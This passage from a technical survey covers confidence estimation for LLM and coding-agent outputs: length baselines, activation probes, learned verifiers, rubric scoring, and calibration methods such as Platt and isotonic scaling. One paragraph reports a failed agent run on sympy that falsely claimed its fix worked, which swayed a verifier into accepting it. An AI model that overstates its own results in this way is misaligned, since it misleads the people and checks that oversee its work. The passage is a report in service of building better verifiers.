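An estimator can predict success without using any information about how a particular attempt went, because some tasks are easier than others. When Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from their seven training benchmarks, HTC reached an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any one of the seven. Some of that score must come from distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones. The five length features alone reached 0.783.

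Length is a strong baseline in other work too. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. The table compares this trained confidence with a predictor that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | Step number and length | Trained confidence | Trained confidence, effect of length removed |
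|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.787 | 0.681 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.855 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.811 |

The trained confidence beats the simple predictor only in WebShop, although the last column shows that it contains information the simple predictor lacks. Lin and colleagues similarly found that agents' own confidence did not consistently outperform the step number. Confidence estimates for whole runs should therefore be compared with length as a baseline, as they were for factual answers.

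Run length seems to predict failure mainly because hard tasks take longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each agent's longer runs failed more often across different tasks, but among different agents on the same task, longer runs succeeded more often.

An estimate of task difficulty helps a system decide whether to hand a task to a person, but it doesn't help the system choose among five attempts at one task, because the difficulty is the same for all five. To evaluate a score meant for choosing among attempts, the builder should compute AUROC only from pairs of attempts at the same task. Hathidara did this for an agent trained in the live environment and found that the agent could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling its good attempts from its bad ones at the same task.

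### Reading the agent's internal state

With an open model, the estimator can use the model's internal activations as well as its output. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested two methods that do this against HTC on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. They labelled the runs by execution, so a judge's mistakes could not affect the comparison.

Their action probe takes the model's last-layer activations at the end of each command and averages them over the run. It compresses this average to 64 numbers, and a logistic regression turns those into a probability. The model computes each activation after reading all earlier replies, so the probe might detect an error message or a surprising result without a feature written for it. The second method uses 28 features that describe how the internal state changes during the run, such as how directly it moves from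 start to finish.

The table gives AUROC for each method. The token-probability column uses a single average over the run.

| Model | Task | Token probability | HTC | Movement | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| | SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| | Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
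| | SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| | Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| | SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| | Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |
| Average | | 0.554 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.761 |

The action probe is best in eight of the nine cases. The exception is DeepSeek on Bash, where the result is based on about 45 successful runs (22.5% of 200 tasks). Only the action probe's results support Mammen and colleagues' conclusion that internal representations are better than output probabilities. The movement features have the same average as HTC, which needs no access to activations.

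All three models are small and old by current standards, and no run lasted more than ten turns. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results cannot show whether the probe detects good attempts or just easy tasks. The comparison also lacks an estimator that uses the replies directly. A few simple features, such as whether the last command raised an error, might achieve much of the probe's performance.

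These features would also work with most commercial models, whose activations outsiders cannot access. Developers who use those models can summarize the record by hand in this way or train a verifier to score the whole run.

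## Using learned verifier scores as features

A learned verifier, like the one in LEVER, is a model trained to score outputs for correctness. It can reduce an agent's run, including hundreds of steps and a final patch, to one number without executing anything. The idea goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GSM8K problems and trained a model to judge solutions to them. Later papers also call such models reward models or critics.

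### From a yes-or-no token to a score

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, describe a typical procedure for coding agents:

1. Agents attempt many software tasks, and the builder saves each run with its patch.
2. Tests label each run as resolved or unresolved.
3. The builder puts the run into a prompt that asks whether the agent resolved the request, and fine-tunes a language model to answer with a single token, YES or NO, that matches the label.
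4. For a new run, the builder reads the log-probabilities of the two tokens, *l*_yes and *l*_no, and computes

score = exp(*l*_yes) / (exp(*l*_yes) + exp(*l*_no)).

Exponentiating a log-probability gives the probability. If the model assigns 0.60 to YES, 0.20 to NO and the rest to other tokens, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

The score lies between 0 and 1 because the denominator is the numerator plus another positive term. Being in this range does not mean that 75% of the runs with a score of 0.75 are correct. Training pushes the score towards the share of successes among similar training runs, but the builder chose the mix of those runs. If two thirds of them were successes, a well-fitted verifier gives 0.67 to a new run that shows no sign of being right or wrong, even if the agent in use succeeds only 20% of the time.

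Some verifiers learn from pairs of answers instead. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, minimize the loss −log σ(*V*(correct) − *V*(wrong)), where *V* is the score and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*). This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't make scores match how often answers are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a verifier trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its raw scores, converted to probabilities, averaged 0.90 on a set of answers, 47% of which were correct.

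An estimator can still use such scores as a feature, because it learns from labelled outputs what each one is worth.

### Picking the best run and judging a single run

Developers usually test a verifier by using it to choose the best of many attempts at each task. Shum and colleagues did this with two early verifiers, A and B, on SWE-bench Verified. Choosing with A raised the success rate by 4.7 points, compared with 4.5 for B. But A's AUROC was 0.095 higher, and its ECE was about a third of B's.

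Two verifiers can be equally good at picking the correct run and still differ this much, because picking only requires comparing runs of the same task. In this invented example, each task has one correct run and one wrong run.

| | Task 1, correct | Task 1, wrong | Task 2, correct | Task 2, wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent verifier | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Inconsistent verifier | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

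Both verifiers choose the correct run every time, but with the inconsistent verifier, no threshold accepts both correct runs and rejects both wrong ones. A confidence estimator usually has only one output to judge, so it needs scores that mean the same thing on every task.

### What the training data does to calibration

The amount of training data had a large effect on calibration. A verifier that Shum and colleagues trained on 500 runs had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs could make worse choices when given more candidates, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong run that is unlike those in the training data and scores too high.

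The ratio of successes to failures also mattered, mostly for calibration. The table shows results on runs by two agents, built on Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. Each of the last two columns gives AUROC, then ECE.

| Successes to failures in training | Share of successes | Flash | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.805, 0.080 | 0.755, 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.782, 0.132 | 0.734, 0.157 |
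| 1:2 | 33% | 0.789, 0.235 | 0.736, 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.789, 0.185 | 0.742, 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.778, 0.349 | 0.738, 0.541 |

From top to bottom, ECE more than quadruples while AUROC hardly changes. The base rate probably explains most of this. Max solves 67.0% of the tasks, about the same as the share of successes in the 2:1 mix. In the 1:8 mix that share is 56 points lower, which is close to the mix's ECE of 0.541. The fit isn't perfect, since 1:4 did better than 1:2, and Flash, which solves 51.6% of the tasks, should have done best with 1:1. Still, the 2:1 ratio that Shum and colleagues adopted may suit strong agents better than weak ones.

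The source of the training tasks had less predictable effects. Of three collections, SWE-rebench gave the highest AUROC on both agents and SWE-smith the lowest ECE (0.033 and 0.039). Combining the two raised ECE to 0.138 and 0.107, worse than either alone. Mixing runs from several models helped more reliably, giving a higher AUROC on both agents than training only on the agent's own runs or only on Claude Sonnet 4's.

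The final verifier, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time, and was trained on about 100,000 runs. It accepts up to 256,000 tokens. Several earlier verifiers were limited to 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the runs would have fit within that limit. When a run is too long to score, the estimator's input needs a separate value to show that the score is missing, just as it does when a program was never run.

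The next table compares SWE-RM with two earlier verifiers. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE, then the success rate when the verifier picks one of 32 runs.

| Agent | SWE-Gym verifier | DeepSWE verifier | SWE-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands-LM-32B | 0.718, 0.164, 41.6% | 0.732, 0.118, 44.6% | 0.748, 0.080, 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 0.776, 0.223, 51.2% | 0.758, 0.124, 53.2% | 0.783, 0.051, 62.0% |
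| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 0.752, 0.283, 65.4% | 0.740, 0.139, 66.2% | 0.768, 0.047, 74.6% |

SWE-RM's clearest gains are in calibration and in choosing among attempts. On Flash, its AUROC is only 0.007 above that of the SWE-Gym verifier, and some of the smaller trial versions scored higher, up to 0.814. Despite an AUROC of 0.776, the SWE-Gym verifier picked attempts that were slightly worse than a single run by the same agent. This may be because its input limit is short, or because it separated easy tasks from hard ones rather than good attempts from bad ones.

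All of these figures measure agreement with the tests of SWE-bench Verified. A score of 0.8 from SWE-RM therefore means roughly an 80% chance of passing those tests, which wrongly reject some patches and wrongly accept others. The training labels cover even less, because they come only from fail-to-pass tests. Shum and colleagues also removed every training task that no run had solved. This excluded tasks with impossible tests, but also tasks that were too hard, so the verifier was trained on fewer attempts that had little chance of success.

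### Does calibration matter for training agents?

Shum and colleagues also used verifier scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Training went smoothly with verifier A but became unstable and collapsed with verifier B. They then combined SWE-RM's score *s* with test results. The reward was 1 + *s* if a run passed the tests, −0.5 + *s* if it was unfinished, and *s* otherwise. The agent trained on this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone.

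They present this as evidence for well-calibrated rewards, but the three-point gain shows only that the score adds useful information to the tests. A better comparison is with an agent trained on a poorly calibrated verifier. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that agent solved 15.0%, while one trained on SWE-RM's scores alone solved 31.3%. However, the poorly calibrated verifier was trained on only 5,000 runs, all from one source, and it also had a lower AUROC, so its worse ranking could account for the whole difference.

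The training method makes some calibration errors irrelevant. It subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts at a task from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those 16 rewards. When the score is the only reward, adding 0.2 to every score or halving every score doesn't change the normalized rewards.

The paper also argues mathematically that a calibrated score gives the same average update as the true labels. Calibration alone cannot guarantee this, because a constant score equal to the success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the agent distinguish successes from failures. A cleaner experiment would train one agent on a verifier's raw scores and another on the same scores recalibrated without changing their order.

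### Weak tests and persuasive agents

Tests and verifiers make different mistakes, which is the main reason to use both. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared them in *R2E-Gym*, using 26 runs per task by a 32-billion-parameter agent. A single run solved 34.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 64.4% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the 26 runs. Choosing among the runs with tests, including ones written by a trained test agent, solved 43.7%, and choosing with a yes-or-no verifier solved 42.8%.

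For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and many others failed on the developers' patch. For a small group of tasks, up to 10% of the tests were toxic, meaning that an incorrect patch passed them and a correct one failed.

The verifier could separate patches that passed the same number of tests, but the agent's own account could sway it. In one failed run on the mathematics library sympy, the agent had claimed that its fix worked and handled the edge cases. The verifier answered YES, and its attention was highest on those claims.

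To measure how much the verifier depended on such passages, Jain and colleagues retrained it without parts of the run.

| Input to the verifier | Accuracy | Success rate when picking from 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full run | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and run without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The paper concludes that the verifier relies on the agent's thoughts more than it should, but its table only partly supports this. Removing the thoughts lowered the verifier's performance at picking runs by 1.4 points. Removing the rest of the run, which includes legitimate evidence such as tool replies and test output, lowered it by another 3.8. Someone building an estimator can still guard against persuasive text by scoring each run with and without the agent's thoughts and using both scores as features.

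To combine verifier scores with test results, Jain and colleagues first kept only the *n* patches with the highest verifier scores. They then gave each patch a test score equal to the number of generated tests it passed, or zero if it did worse than the others on the project's existing tests. Finally, they added the test score to the verifier score. Here is an invented example with *n* = 3.

| Patch | Tests passed | Verifier score | Combined score |
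|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.10 | dropped |
| 2 | 7 | 0.40 | 7.40 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.90 | 7.90 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.95 | 6.95 |

Patch 3 is selected. The verifier score is at most 1, so it mainly breaks ties among the remaining patches. Patch 1 passed the most tests, perhaps because of a toxic test, but its verifier score had already eliminated it.

The combination solved 51.0% of the tasks, over seven points more than either signal alone. It solved 47.4% without the generated tests and 49.8% without the first filter. As with CodeT's score, an estimator should receive the two parts as separate features.

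### What a verifier adds after the tests

The gain is much smaller when the tests are good. Orlanski and colleagues trained small verifiers on CodeContests and on GSM8K problems solved with code, then ranked programs that had already passed the first ten of each benchmark's own tests. Their baseline was the most common program among those that passed. The table gives the chance that the top choice from 64 programs is correct.

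| Method | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common program, no tests | 2.6% | 84.2% | 66.4% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, no tests | 6.3% | 81.4% | 69.7% |
| Ten tests, then most common program | 17.1% | 92.5% | 86.1% |
| Ten tests, then verifier | 18.1% | 90.1% | 86.6% |
| All tests | 20.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% |

After ten tests, adding the verifier improved results by about a point on CodeContests and half a point on MBPP, but worsened them by more than two points on HumanEval. The verifier was not trained on HumanEval or MBPP. Self-generated tests leave more mistakes for a verifier to catch, which probably explains much of the larger gain in R2E-Gym.

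The verifiers were also weakest on programs that ran but failed a test, which is where the tests were most useful. They ranked these programs near the middle, at 65 out of 128 on average, whereas they already ranked programs with syntax errors near the bottom, at 97 on average.

The value of a score therefore has to be measured among outputs with the same test result. Suppose a program has passed its self-generated tests and has an 84% chance of being correct, as in the earlier example. Among programs that pass, the verifier gives a high score to 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. A high score then raises the confidence to 89%, and a low score lowers it to 68%. Among all wrong programs, including those that crash, perhaps only 20% get a high score. Using that rate instead of the 50% would raise the confidence after a high score to 95%, which is too high because the 20% includes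 wrong programs that the tests have already ruled out.

### Rubrics and second opinions

Existing models can also supply a score without any training or tests. In Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores a project and writes a checklist for the task. The items cover the size of the change, the requirements in the issue, the integrity of the code base and the expected behaviour when run. Each has a weight *w* from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads a patch and marks each item *s* as 0 or 1. The score is

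*S* = Σ*ws* / Σ*w*.

A patch that meets requirements with weights 3, 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2 scores 7/9 ≈ 0.78. The score is the weighted share of requirements met, not a 78% chance that the patch is correct, since one missed requirement can make a patch wrong.

Selecting one of 16 Qwen3-32B runs per task by rubric score solved 40.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.1% when selecting with a judge that read only the issue and the patch, 33.6% with generated tests, and 22.6% at random. The rubric score had an AUROC of 0.886 against the official tests, higher than any of SWE-RM's, but it was evaluated on runs from a different and weaker agent, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

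Some low scores seem to point to faults that the official tests miss. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed rubric items as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It classified the other 46% as redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task. GPT-5 also did the grading, so human reviewers would give a more independent check.

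For answers in plain text, a second model can simply read the first model's answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how improbable the second model finds it. If the answer has *T* tokens and the second model gives them the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, the cross-model perplexity is

exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*_T) / *T*).

Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02 give a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is 1 when the second model assigns every token a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit, so it isn't on a probability scale. The second model generates no text, so computing the score takes little computation. A variant, cross-model entropy, measures how spread out the second model's predicted probabilities are at each position, whichever token the first model wrote.

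On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own entropy. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K (0.623 against 0.584). On TriviaQA without a source text, the first model's own entropy had the higher AUROC (0.779 against 0.750).

The method fails when both models make the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. The method can also penalize a correct answer for unexpected wording. Gorbett and Jana did not test it on code, where correct programs can be written in many ways. If there is time for the second model to solve the problem itself, comparing the two answers can work far better, and this reached an AUROC of 0.898 on GSM8K.

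### Scoring each step

An outcome verifier scores a finished output. A step-level verifier, or process reward model, scores a solution after each step, so a system can abandon a bad attempt early. Training a step-level verifier requires a label for every step. People can write these labels, but it costs less to have a model finish the solution several times from each step. If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the label for that step is 3/8.

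This label depends on the model that finishes the solution. A strong model may recover from a wrong step when a weak one cannot. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that the verifier's input does not include which model is solving the problem, so its score cannot be right for every model. They tested one verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on solutions by six models. Here are the ECEs for three of the models, before and after they retrained the verifier's last layer on measured success rates.

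| Model solving the problems | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The original scores were mostly too high. On MATH-500 the error was largest for the weakest model, but on the harder AIME problems it was largest for the two models trained for long reasoning. A constant score near zero would do as well as the 0.004, because Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems.

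Park and colleagues also give clearer evidence than the reinforcement learning results that calibration matters. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed to get at least one success with probability *C* is

*N* = log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up.

For *C* = 0.99, this gives 7 attempts if *p* is 0.5 and 44 if it is 0.1. An overconfident verifier therefore leads to too few attempts. With a fixed 64 attempts per problem, Llama-3.2-1B solved 47.6% of MATH-500. When the original scores were used to set the number, it made about one attempt per problem and solved 22.8%. With the retrained scores, it made 64% as many attempts as with the fixed number and solved 46.2%. Part of this improvement comes from using a deliberately low estimate of *p* with the retrained scores, one that the true value was meant to exceed 90% of the time.

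*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also found overestimation and proposed another recalibration method, which substantially improved calibration for verifiers that already ranked solutions reliably.

### When the scored model changes

A builder may train a verifier on one model's outputs and then switch to a stronger model. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 15 models, each of which solved problems and judged the solutions of all the others. These judges were prompted rather than trained, but trained verifiers could well behave similarly. As the solving model got stronger, judges caught far fewer of its errors, which raised *f*, while their acceptance of correct answers, *t*, rose only slightly. Harder problems lowered *t* without a clear trend in *f*. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same effect of model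 strength in difficult mathematics, where errors by Claude Sonnet 4 were easier to identify than those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Suppose *t* is 0.9 throughout, but *f* rises from 0.1 for an old model to 0.3 for a new one.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are correct | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of being correct if the verifier accepts | 79% | 88% |
| Chance of being correct if the verifier rejects | 5% | 25% |

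An estimator fitted to the old model would be underconfident about the new model's outputs, especially the rejected ones. If the new model made subtler errors but was not right more often, the estimator would instead be overconfident about accepted outputs.

A verifier can also stay fairly well calibrated when the model it scores changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor converted a 27-billion-parameter model into a verifier and calibrated it on 1,024 maths answers by four models. They then used its scores as rewards to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 of that model's answers, the verifier's ECE was 0.074, and its average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout. Both researchers work for the company that built the verifier, and they trained the model with these rewards only once. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 72% to 77%, so this was a mild test of whether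 calibration survives changes in the model.

Calibration got worse when the problems changed. On problems that the small model mostly failed, the average score was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct, although the AUROC was still 0.89. On short Python tasks, programs with an uncalibrated score above 0.9 were correct 74% of the time, compared with 87% for maths answers. This is likely because some faults show only when the code runs, which was also a problem for AutoRefine's judge.

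*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, recommends watching for such drift by tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between verifiers, and high scores with little independent support. These checks need no labels, but estimating the new success rate at a given score requires fresh labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 100 labelled programs to lower their verifier's ECE on the Python tasks from 0.142 to 0.090.

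## Combining the signals and testing the estimator

By now a builder may have ten numbers for each output, including a test pass rate, a count of failed tool calls and a verifier score. The estimator must combine them into one probability. Most mistakes at this stage make the estimator appear to perform better on the builder's own data than it will in use, so the order of the steps matters.

### Dividing the labelled data

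The builder uses the labelled outputs to fit the model, rescale its probabilities, choose a threshold and test the result. Each of these steps needs its own data. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), for example, keeps separate fitting, calibration and test sets. If labels are scarce, the builder can divide the tasks into five parts, fit on four and predict the fifth, and repeat until every output has a prediction from a model that was not fitted on its task.

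The data must be split into training and test sets by task. Suppose a model wrote ten programs for each of 200 tasks. A random split of the programs would put some from the same task in both sets. Plan disagreement has the same value for all ten, so a flexible estimator can use that value to identify the task and predict a test program's result from the results of the training programs for that task. This doesn't work on new tasks, so the test can overstate how well the estimator performs on them. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) uses problems translated into many programming languages and keeps all translations of a problem in the same set.

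Several outputs for one task also contain less information than the same number of independent outputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, had five models answer the same 500 maths problems. Errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. At that correlation, *m* answers to one problem are worth about *m* / (1 + 0.45(*m* − 1)) independent ones, so five answers are worth about 1.8.

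### Fitting the model

Logistic regression works with odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), so a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. It adds up the features on a logarithmic scale:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ.

Fitting the estimator means finding the weights that minimize the log loss, which is −log *p* for a correct output and −log(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. Simply averaging the features works poorly because a high pass rate suggests a correct output and high token entropy suggests a wrong one, so the two signals cancel out.

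With many features and few labels, some weights will fit noise. A penalty on large weights reduces this. Grotov and Malykh added λ(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*₅₀|) to the loss, which sets the weights of weak features to exactly zero. A penalty on the squares of the weights shrinks them all but keeps every feature.

The number of cases with the rarer outcome limits how many features the data can support. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) follows a common guideline of at least ten such cases per feature. If 85% of outputs are correct, seven features need 70 incorrect outputs, which takes about 470 labelled outputs in total. *VERDI* (2026), which estimates confidence in a judge's verdicts, uses at most seven features for datasets as small as 500 examples.

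A small tree model splits the data with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent searched more than seven times. It can therefore fit effects that rise and then fall, which a single regression weight cannot. It also needs more data than the regression, so a builder should adopt one only if it has a lower Brier score on tasks that were not used to fit either model.

The marker for programs that nobody ran enters the regression as a feature. Let *r* be 1 if the system ran the tests and 0 if it didn't, and let *x* be the share passed. The tests then contribute

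*r*(*a* + *wx*)

to the log-odds. With *b* = 0.41, *a* = −0.98 and *w* = 2.23, a program that passes everything gets 84%, one that fails everything gets 36%, and one that nobody ran stays at 60%. These are the values from the earlier self-test update.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the odds by a separate factor for each signal gives the wrong result when the signals overlap. In the earlier verifier example, the factor is 3.5 for the test pass and 4 for the high verifier score, so treating the signals as independent gives odds of 1.5 × 3.5 × 4 = 21, or 95%. But among programs that have already passed the tests, a high score multiplies the odds by only 1.6, so the odds are 1.5 × 3.5 × 1.6 = 8.4, or 89%.

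A regression fitted on both signals avoids most of this, because it estimates what the score adds to the test result. One weight per signal may still not be enough. In this example, 20% of wrong programs pass the tests, and half of those get a high score. Since 20% of all wrong programs get a high score, the rate among those that fail the tests is 12.5%. If correct programs get high scores 80% of the time whether or not they pass, a high score multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 6.4 after a failed test and by 1.6 after a passed one. Adding the product of the two signals as a third feature lets the regression fit both cases. *When to Trust the Map* (2026), which maps software vulnerabilities in cars to attack techniques, uses such products so that confidence rises most when the model's answers are stable and a verifier also supports them.

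Overlap between checks doesn't always distort estimates much. Lee and colleagues predicted the share of answers that a sequence of two checks would accept, assuming the checks were independent. Using the checks' actual joint behaviour instead changed that share by an average of 0.92 percentage points over 68 sequences. Their predictions of the error rate were also off by about one percentage point, which is large relative to a target of 1.5%.

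Their measurements also show that some checks are much more informative than others. When an 8-billion-parameter model solved the problem again, it reached the proposed answer for 80.2% of correct answers and 9.0% of wrong ones, so agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by about 9. When the original model was asked whether its own answer was correct, it accepted 72.5% of correct answers and 54.5% of wrong ones at the best cut-off, so acceptance multiplies the odds by 1.3.

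### Platt and isotonic rescaling

The fitted probabilities may still be too high or too low, especially if the model has many features. **Platt scaling** fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, on separate labelled data:

*p*′ = σ(*a* · log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*), where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*u*).

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.6, a raw confidence of 99% becomes 85%, 90% becomes 62%, and 60% becomes 40%. The order of the confidences stays the same as long as *a* is positive, so AUROC doesn't change. Temperature scaling is the special case with *b* = 0.

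**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. With the outputs sorted by score, it finds the values *m*₁ ≤ *m*₂ ≤ … ≤ *m*ₙ that minimize

Σ(*z*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²,

where *z*ᵢ is the label. Whenever a label breaks the order, the method averages it with its neighbours. Six outputs with the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 get the probabilities 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. It can correct any rising curve, but here it gives 100% confidence on the evidence of two outputs. Spiess and colleagues chose Platt scaling because some of their datasets had only a few hundred examples. In their tests, even Platt scaling could take more than 64 labels to become useful, and it kept improving into the hundreds.

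### What rescaling repaired in 2024

That study covers old models (GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2), but it still shows most clearly what rescaling can and cannot do. The models wrote short functions, completed lines and repaired bugs. Confidence based on token probabilities had an ECE between 0.09 and 0.73 before rescaling. The table gives some of the results for GPT-3.5 and omits ECE where the rescaled scores had almost no skill.

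| Task | Confidence measure | ECE before | ECE after | Skill before | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | Average token probability | 0.46 | 0.04 | −0.87 | 0.08 |
| Line completion | Stated confidence | 0.42 | – | −0.92 | 0.00 |
| HumanEval | Probability of the whole program | 0.63 | 0.09 | −1.70 | 0.15 |
| HumanEval | Average token probability | 0.23 | – | −0.18 | −0.02 |
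| Bug repair (Defects4J) | Average token probability | 0.73 | – | −3.39 | −0.03 |

Platt scaling cut the average ECE over all measures, models and tasks from 0.32 to 0.03, but part of that fall doesn't reflect more useful confidence scores. Stated confidence had no useful relation to whether a completed line passed its tests, so scaling moved the confidence for every line close to the base rate of 33%. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". Some measures ended with a skill score of at least 0.05, which the German weather service treats as the minimum for a good forecast. Among those, ECE still fell from 0.38 to 0.05, so scaling did improve calibration where the scores were informative.

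The result also depended on how correctness was labeled. About 33% of GPT-3.5's completed lines passed the tests, and 24% matched the original line exactly. Without rescaling, the confidence measures were well calibrated only for exact matches on code completion, presumably because the models learned to predict the original text. An estimator fitted to exact matches would give an average confidence of 24% on lines that pass their tests 33% of the time.

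In another test, GPT-3.5 had to say whether its completion was correct after seeing five earlier completions in the prompt, labelled with their outcomes. Random examples did not help, but examples chosen for their similarity to the new case raised the skill score, measured after rescaling, from 0 to 0.15, the best result for line completion.

### Calibration within groups

An estimator can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within every group of programs. If 90% of Python programs and 50% of Rust programs are right, and there are equally many of each, an estimator that always gives 70% has an ECE of 0. Multicalibration also requires calibration within each group, so that 80% of the Rust programs given a probability of 80% are right.

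Campos and colleagues tested this on 171,420 outputs from three open models. They grouped the outputs by programming language, length and complexity. Their starting score was the average token likelihood over the whole output, including the reasoning, which worked better than averaging over only the code or only the last 40 tokens.

One method is a linear regression that adds a separate correction for each group to the raw confidence. Another repeatedly finds the combination of group and confidence range with the largest error, weighted by size, and refits the confidence there with a Platt-like curve. It continues until the Brier score on validation data stops improving.

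| Benchmark | Model | Platt scaling | Regression with groups | Step-by-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | 0.377 | 0.463 | 0.480 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.187 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| MultiPL-E | Qwen3-Coder | 0.064 | 0.304 | 0.221 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.069 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 0.125 | 0.242 | 0.151 |
| McEval | Qwen3-Coder | 0.160 | 0.297 | 0.317 |
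| | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.097 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 0.093 | 0.447 | 0.479 |
| Average | | 0.147 | 0.355 | 0.347 |

The abstract reports a gain of 0.37 over standard calibration, but the average in these eight cases is about 0.20. The simple regression does as well as the step-by-step method, so most builders can just include the groups as features. An older step-by-step method that shifts each small bin by a constant did worse than Platt scaling in seven of the eight cases.

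The largest gain, for GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, probably came mostly from detecting missing code rather than from judging code. That model failed mainly by producing no executable code, and a group based on code length can identify such failures. With outputs that lacked executable code excluded, Qwen3-Coder's skill score on LiveCodeBench still rose from 0.278 with a simple binning method to 0.425 with the regression, so grouping also helps when the output contains executable code.

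On McEval, a benchmark with 40 programming languages, grouping by programming language helped more than grouping by length or complexity. Complexity helped least and overlapped with length, but using all three together worked best. For Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs, the mean squared calibration error was 0.250 after Platt scaling and 0.036 after the step-by-step method. The square roots of these values give typical errors of 50 and 19 percentage points. Some of the remaining error may be noise, since each language has few tasks.

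### Testing on later data and on a new model

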